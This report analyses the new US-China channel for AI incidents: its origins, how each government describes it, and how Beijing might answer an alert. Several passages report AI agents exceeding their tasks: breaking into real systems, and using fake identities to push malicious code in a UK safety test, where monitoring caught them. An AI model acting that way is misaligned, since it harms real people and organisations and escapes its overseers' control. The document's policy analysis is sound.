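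The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence," President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese passage uses "AI" every time.

The two governments are most likely describing the same channel under different names, because the administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Many people use the term only for systems far more capable than humans, which would make the channel very narrow.

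The Chinese versions also differ from one another in a smaller way. The English text has "AI incidents", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) has "AI-related incidents", as does Chinese-language coverage. An "AI incident" suggests that a system went wrong, while an "AI-related" one could also be a cyberattack by people using an AI tool. The difference may be only a matter of translation, but the two governments would have to agree on the meaning before anyone could decide what to report.

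### From Geneva to New York

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange because officials had already met. Their first talks on AI were in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council official and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

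Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator took part in the talks in supporting roles. The talks also covered disputes that had little to do with accidents, including surveillance technology, human rights and American export controls on AI chips. Geopolitechs thinks Beijing valued the dialogue mostly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had valued climate talks.

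In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the September 2026 summit, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks and the State Department post that had helped to run them both ended with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on who had staffed the talks.

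Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed on talks between the governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman on developing and governing AI, but the quoted remarks don't mention non-state actors.

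The two governments then had informal contact. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, and Bessent had "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at a G20 finance meeting, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

The formal session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

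Berkowitz reported that Bessent used the New York talks to press for the channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

Neither country's leaders had been keen to restrain AI development that month. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump dismissed warnings of an existential threat from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and that Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings by an American AI executive "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. An alert channel was probably easier to accept because it does not require either country to slow its AI development.

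### How American officials describe the channel

Bessent gave the fullest account in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

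Bessent said each government would quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This differs from most requests on the defense telephone link, such as Austin's after the balloon shootdown, because the caller would be reporting a problem with its own models. It is unclear whether a government could also use the channel to ask about the other side's models.

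The Chinese text does not mention testing before release or human authority over decisions, so these are best read as American hopes for the agenda. Xi described a somewhat different purpose in Washington, telling Trump that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". That wording emphasizes people who abuse the technology more than systems that fail.

Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects a "globalist scheme of control" for AI, Stan reported. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Exchanging testing practices is compatible with both positions as long as neither government has to adopt the other's practices.

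In an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri calls the channel a good first step but points out that notification only helps after something has gone wrong. He proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's exchange of testing practices would touch on the same subject but would not oblige developers to do anything.

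### Why treasury and trade officials lead

The treasury secretary leads the channel for the United States. His counterpart in New York was the vice premier who runs China's trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry said it would follow up through the same economic and trade talks. No defense official has a public role in the channel.

This has some advantages. The New York meeting was the eighth round of the trade consultations, so officials on both sides know each other and are used to meeting. He Lifeng also ranks well above the foreign ministry department that led the Chinese team in Geneva.

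The trade talks may also be better protected from quarrels over Taiwan. Beijing's retaliation for Pelosi's 2022 visit affected military contacts but not trade talks. A channel belonging to the two defense ministries could have been an obvious one to suspend.

The disadvantage is that the AI talks now depend on the trade talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than contentious subjects such as AI and chip controls. China raised chip controls in Geneva, and it has even more reason to raise them with the officials who negotiate trade. An argument about chips could therefore hold up work on AI incidents, even though the two are largely unrelated.

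Trade officials would also have to rely on other departments for the facts. If a model broke into a military network, neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry would know first, and neither could order the armed forces to hold back. China's foreign ministry had a similar problem during the EP-3 crisis, when it could not speak for the officers holding the crew.

The officials who negotiate a channel don't have to be the ones who operate it, though. Washington could assign its end to another department, and Beijing has not announced which ministry will be responsible for its own. China's foreign ministry announced the plan for talks in May, and its commerce ministry announced the first session in September.

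### What the public texts leave open

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". So far, the governments have published much less about it than about the older defense telephone link, whose calling procedure the two defense ministries set out in 2015. The table compares the two lines.

| | Defense telephone link | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
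| What it is for | Urgent matters between the two militaries | "Incidents", with no definition |
| Who uses it | Defense ministers, or other senior officials and officers | Not public |
| How to start a call | A written proposal with names, a reason and a time | Not public |
| Time allowed for a reply | 24 hours | Not public |
| If the line is down | Consider an unsecured one | Not public |

Officials may have settled some of this in private. The defense link was also vague at first, and its calling procedure came seven years after the agreement.

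The definition of an incident is probably the hardest gap to fill. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents, while the American proposal in New York was about threats to national security. Two events from the summer of 2026 show how much these standards could differ.

In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that individual medical records had been exposed, EconoTimes reports. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model in a British security test had created fake identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code.

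Neither event threatened China's national security, so Washington would have had no reason to send an alert under the New York proposal. Both involved an American company's model and might count as serious under Bessent's later wording. Beijing might want to hear about such cases anyway, since a model that breaks into an Australian website could break into a Chinese one.

Both events also involved models from private companies. A government can only pass on what it knows, and neither text covers how companies would report incidents to their own government.

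Even with a clear threshold for alerts, the public texts would not commit the receiving government to reply, keep the information confidential or refrain from retaliating while it checks the facts. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The EconoTimes article also quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information but warns that distrust could get in the way.

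Bessent's remarks show some of that distrust. On 20 November he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he expects China to send alerts about its models, he presumably wants to hear about these attacks in particular. But by sending an alert about them, Beijing would in effect admit what he alleges.

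### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no public sign that the next session took place, at least as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened there, the governments had still not announced a date for the next exchange, EconoTimes reported. A week later, Abiri's article still described the session as planned for November.

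The session seems to have been delayed, judging by the Chinese commerce ministry's past announcements. The ministry publicized the September talks on AI within four days. On 19 November it announced that the new Board of Trade had first met by video six days earlier, Ng reported. It would be odd for the ministry to announce that meeting but not one on AI. The two governments may instead count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, which lasted about an hour, as the promised exchange.

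That conversation did cover AI. Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

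The most specific result comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the first wording would clearly cover a drone that picks its own target.

Either version would go further than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi affirmed that statement together, whereas Bessent was summarizing a private conversation in a television interview. He did not say whether the agreement was in writing, and he mentioned no progress on the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

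## What does the record predict for an AI emergency?

Past calls suggest that Beijing would listen to a warning about a danger but avoid a call that blamed it for causing one. Neither government has published rules for the AI incident channel, so those calls are the best guide to how the two would use it. Past uses of force also made contact harder, and speed would matter more in an AI emergency than in past crises.

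None of the past cases involved AI, so the predictions in the table are inferences from loosely similar events. The table covers only calls from Washington to Beijing.

| AI emergency | Blame and force | Pace | Closest past case | Likely response in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American autonomous weapon collides or fires | Blame falls on Washington; force used | Over in seconds | Embassy bombing, 1999; EP-3, 2001 | Silence at first, then the foreign ministry summons the ambassador |
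| An AI agent of unclear origin attacks American computers | Washington suspects Beijing; no armed force | Hours or days | Balloon, 2023 | Denial through diplomats; a senior call declined |
| An American model escapes and spreads to China | Blame falls on an American company; no force | Hours to weeks | Milley's calls, 2020–21 | Takes the warning, reveals little |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse a model | Blame falls on neither government | Varies | Clinton's call about Pakistan, 1998 | Answers |

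### A weapon that malfunctions

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military would want to tell the PLA that the system's behavior was unintended. Clinton had a similar message for Jiang after the Belgrade bombing and was ready to apologize, but it took him about six days to deliver it by phone. An American admission of fault would therefore not guarantee a quick conversation.

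Casualties would probably affect the length of an AI crisis more than its cause would, judging by how much longer the EP-3 crisis lasted than the dispute over the underwater glider. A crisis would probably last longer if a drone sank a fishing boat than if it rammed an empty hull.

Washington might be just as hard to convince if the weapon were Chinese. In 2023 Beijing said that an unmanned airship had strayed by accident, and Washington did not believe it. An American admiral who was told that a Chinese drone had malfunctioned would have no quick way to check. The crews of the *Cowpens* and the *Decatur* could at least talk to the Chinese ships nearby, but an unmanned vessel may have nobody listening to the radio.

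### An attack of unknown origin

An attack by an AI agent would be harder to handle, because the victim might not know whom to call. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that governments may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack.

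Within about a week in November 2026, the United States had a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights, bank outages that affected transactions, and trouble with internal systems at the National Security Agency. Skinner's *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (2026) reports that officials found no evidence of a common cause or an attack. President Trump blamed the flight problem on "very old equipment that had a heart attack". In the same period, the FBI warned companies that hackers were using autonomous AI tools and that human defenders might not keep up, according to Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026). That warning was about attackers in general and is not evidence that anyone caused the outages. Many Americans suspected an attack anyway, and an official calling Beijing on the first day could not have said what had happened.

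If Washington accused Beijing, the balloon case suggests that Chinese diplomats would deny it and the defense minister would decline to talk. An innocent government has a reason to answer, as the Americans did in October 2020 when PLA officers accused them of planning an attack. But China's leaders may not know at first whether the accusation is true. A contractor, a company or a criminal in China could have launched the agent. Officials would want to find out before they denied anything, and Washington would take the delay as a sign of guilt.

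### An escaped model, or someone else's crime

A call to warn the other side that one's own model has escaped would be more like Milley's calls to Li Zuocheng. The caller would offer facts that the other side needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, and the listener could thank the caller and report to superiors. Chinese officials would have good reason to take such a call, though they might say nothing about what the model had done inside China.

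Xiao cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Defenders contained it with help from an open-source model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Xiao argues that this shows the value of international cooperation. But it is weak evidence that governments would cooperate, because anyone can download an open-source model without Beijing's approval.

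China would be less likely to warn the United States than the reverse. A Chinese developer who lost control of a model would have to report the problem to officials who may fear taking bad news to the top, and those officials would need permission to tell a foreign government. Freeman and McFarland describe a system built to pass information down more than up.

Misuse by a third party is the easiest case. When Clinton called Jiang about Pakistan's nuclear plans in 1998, neither man was to blame for them. Xiao also considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts likewise see room for work on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. An answered call can still fail, as Clinton's did when Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998.

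The case gets harder if the criminals are using a Chinese model. Bessent has already complained about attackers using Chinese models. A call about such an attack would carry an accusation, and Beijing might decline it as it has declined others.

### One attack, hour by hour

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well several advanced AI models could hack. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions, including using fake identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project. The person reviewing the code rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

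These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. One agent had kept trying for 34 hours, according to Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity group that cites AISI's findings.

Suppose an American company had run the test and the software project belonged to a Chinese company. The timetable below is an inference. It adds the delays from three past crises to the 34 hours from the real case, on the assumption that the alert came at the end of those hours.

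| Hours after the agent's first move | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts on the Chinese project |
| 34 | The American company's monitoring raises an alert |
| 35 | The company stops every run |
| 46 | Officials talk, if Beijing takes 12 hours as in 2001 |
| 58 | Officials talk, if it takes about 24 hours as in 2009 |
| 82 | Diplomats make contact, if Beijing declines a call and two days pass as in 2023 |

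The timetable is optimistic because it assumes that the company tells Washington at once and that Washington calls at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AISI made its own incident public on 4 August, a week after the alert. If Washington had learned of the attack only then, it could not have called until more than eight days after the agent's first move.

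In every row, the company stops the agent before the two governments speak, so the call does nothing to contain it. Its purpose would be to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, before Chinese leaders decided how to respond. A call after twelve hours might be soon enough if they were still gathering facts, but a call after two days might be too late.

Beijing could also learn of the attack first. In the real case, the reviewer and another outsider both became suspicious of the code. If Chinese engineers noticed it at hour 10, Chinese officials could spend the next 24 hours watching American computers carry out an attack that Washington had not heard of. If Beijing called during that time, the American who answered would truthfully say they knew nothing about it, and would sound evasive.

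The explanation would be awkward even when it came. AISI could not say for certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An American official would have to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident, that the company did not fully understand it, and that it had removed the safety filters to test how well the model could attack. All of this would be true, but a suspicious listener might take the last part as a confession.

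If the company could not stop the agent, the delays would matter much more. Ruhl imagines an advanced AI in a third country that behaves strangely and tries to reach critical infrastructure, leaving Washington and Beijing "only minutes" to work together. Even a 12-hour delay, as in 2001, would be too long. The people running the affected systems would have to respond themselves, much as crews on a collision course talk to each other by ship's radio. AISI worked directly with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. In a fast emergency, the first useful contact between the two countries may likewise be between companies' security teams.

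### Would fear of AI make Beijing pick up?

Optimists can point to the restart of talks on AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May because the release of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest until Mythos changed that. Fear also led the PLA to ask for a call itself in 2020.

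China's government takes AI accidents seriously at home too. Its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as Elmgren and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group. They recommend that civilian institutions host the channel, since political shocks may disrupt military ones more easily.

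Another argument is that the receiver of a warning gives up nothing. Teng, an expert quoted in China Daily, lists crisis communication as an area for cooperation and says cooperation "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection."

Pessimists answer that Beijing has kept quiet when it was accused and when its leaders did not yet know what to say, and that an AI emergency would combine both conditions. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, adds that a 2020 PLA strategy text suggests using unavoidable crises for political ends, so taking a call early might look like giving up the initiative. China's leaders would also depend on companies for the facts. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities understand the most advanced models while governments have the power to act. Beijing already had trouble in 2001, when its own officials on Hainan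 sent five conflicting reports.

Fear of AI is a weaker reason for Beijing to answer a hotline than it seems. In 2020, Beijing feared a specific American attack, and Milley could tell Chinese officials that none was coming. A general fear of AI gives them a reason to set up a channel, but not to answer a particular call unless the caller knows something about the model causing the trouble. An American caller would have that knowledge if an American model escaped, but much less often if an attack's origin were unknown.

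Being civilian does not protect the channel much either, because Beijing's retaliation for Pelosi's visit also affected civilian cooperation, such as work on climate change. The channel's link to trade officials may protect it better.

The third argument holds up best, at least for warnings about the caller's own systems. But most real calls would also ask for something, if only that the other side hold off on retaliating. The pessimists are probably right about the first day and about any call that contains an accusation. A plain warning has a good chance of reaching the other side, though perhaps through an embassy.

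### Washington could be the silent side

The closest the two countries have come so far to an AI emergency resulted from an American mistake. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report of 18 September. During the conflict between the United States and Iran that spring, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

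The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told reporters they were not aware of the matter. The spokesperson may have been avoiding the question, but there is no public sign that Washington told Beijing what had nearly happened. The article suggests that the near miss led to the AI incident channel, because the New York talks began two days after CNN's report. But officials had already discussed an emergency channel in May, so the report can at most have added urgency.

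If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have been the accuser, and Washington would have had to explain an embarrassing mistake during a war. Washington might well have waited until it had an agreed account, as the Chinese foreign ministry did in 2001. An alert can also reveal what a government can detect and what its companies' unreleased models can do, and an administration intent on keeping its lead in AI would be reluctant to disclose either.

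Washington may also be silent because it does not know about an incident. Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computers in three incidents. Testers had told the models they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later counted four incidents, after a scan of its records sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. A company that has to search its records to find incidents cannot warn its government early, so the government has nothing to pass on.

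### Which proposals would fix past failures?

Several proposals address the failures of earlier calls, though none would compel a government to talk. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's idea of a text line that would let the receiving side acknowledge a message without formally replying. If the acknowledgment were automatic, no official would need permission to send it, and the callers in 2009 and 2022 would at least have known that their messages had arrived. Text also suits a system that prefers to settle its position before responding. In 2001, Powell's letter got an answer when his phone call did not. A receipt would not show that anyone senior had read the message, and it would not have changed Beijing's mind in 2023.

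Giving duty officers permission to reply would save more time than dropping the 48 hours' notice that Elmgren and Koh object to on the defense telephone link. The 2015 terms already let a caller skip the notice in a crisis, so the larger obstacle is waiting for the other side to approve the call. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and the government's AI testing center as hosts in Washington, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator in Beijing. Xiao would start with designated contact points in the relevant agencies. Either plan depends on Beijing letting a junior official speak to foreigners, which it has resisted. Standing permission to send one sentence, such as "we have your message and are checking", would be easier to grant than freedom to discuss the incident.

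Beijing has not publicly named its host for the AI dialogue. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said to ask the department in charge, without naming it. Asia Society argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize the next step.

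Agreed thresholds would help with the old disagreement over what counts as a crisis. 虎嗅网 describes the main dispute as who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The July test and the near-boarding of the Chinese ship would probably both fall short of that. With a threshold that high, officials would not use the channel until the first disaster, when they would be under pressure.

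Kyle Chan of Brookings favors limited exchanges, which would be a gentler start. He calls them "selective sharing" and would include information that is already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is a suitable model, because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. Ruhl's proposal is closer to arms control. He would copy a 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reporting nuclear accidents and might add advance notice of large training runs, which neither government seems likely to give its main competitor.

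Experts disagree about how often to use the line. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges to keep it in working order, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking". Chen would reserve hotlines for real emergencies, so that Beijing stops seeing them as a way for Americans to avoid the consequences of their actions. The record of the defense telephone link partly supports Chen's view, since years of test calls and holiday greetings did not make Chinese officials answer in a crisis. But those calls tested the equipment. A drill in which each side had to approve and send a reply to a mock alert would test the step that has failed.

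Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings modelled on the maritime consultative agreement, with shared definitions, notification procedures and a review after each incident. Beijing has skipped or cancelled the maritime meetings during disputes, so the model suits reviews better than emergencies. The proposal would also leave physical accidents involving military AI to the existing defense channels. Communication about a malfunctioning weapon would then depend on the defense telephone link, which has a poor record after the use of force.

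Track II could serve as a backup, as it did in 2020, and it may be more useful for AI because so much of the expertise is outside government. But it is getting weaker. Freeman and McFarland point to the closure of the U.S. Institute of Peace, where both worked, and the hollowing out of the Wilson Center, which Congress also funded. Xiao says Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet and need to be able to do so without fearing trouble when they travel later. The unofficial warnings of 2020 had weeks to reach the Pentagon. In an emergency lasting hours, Track II would help only if a scientist in one country already had the phone number of the right person in the other.
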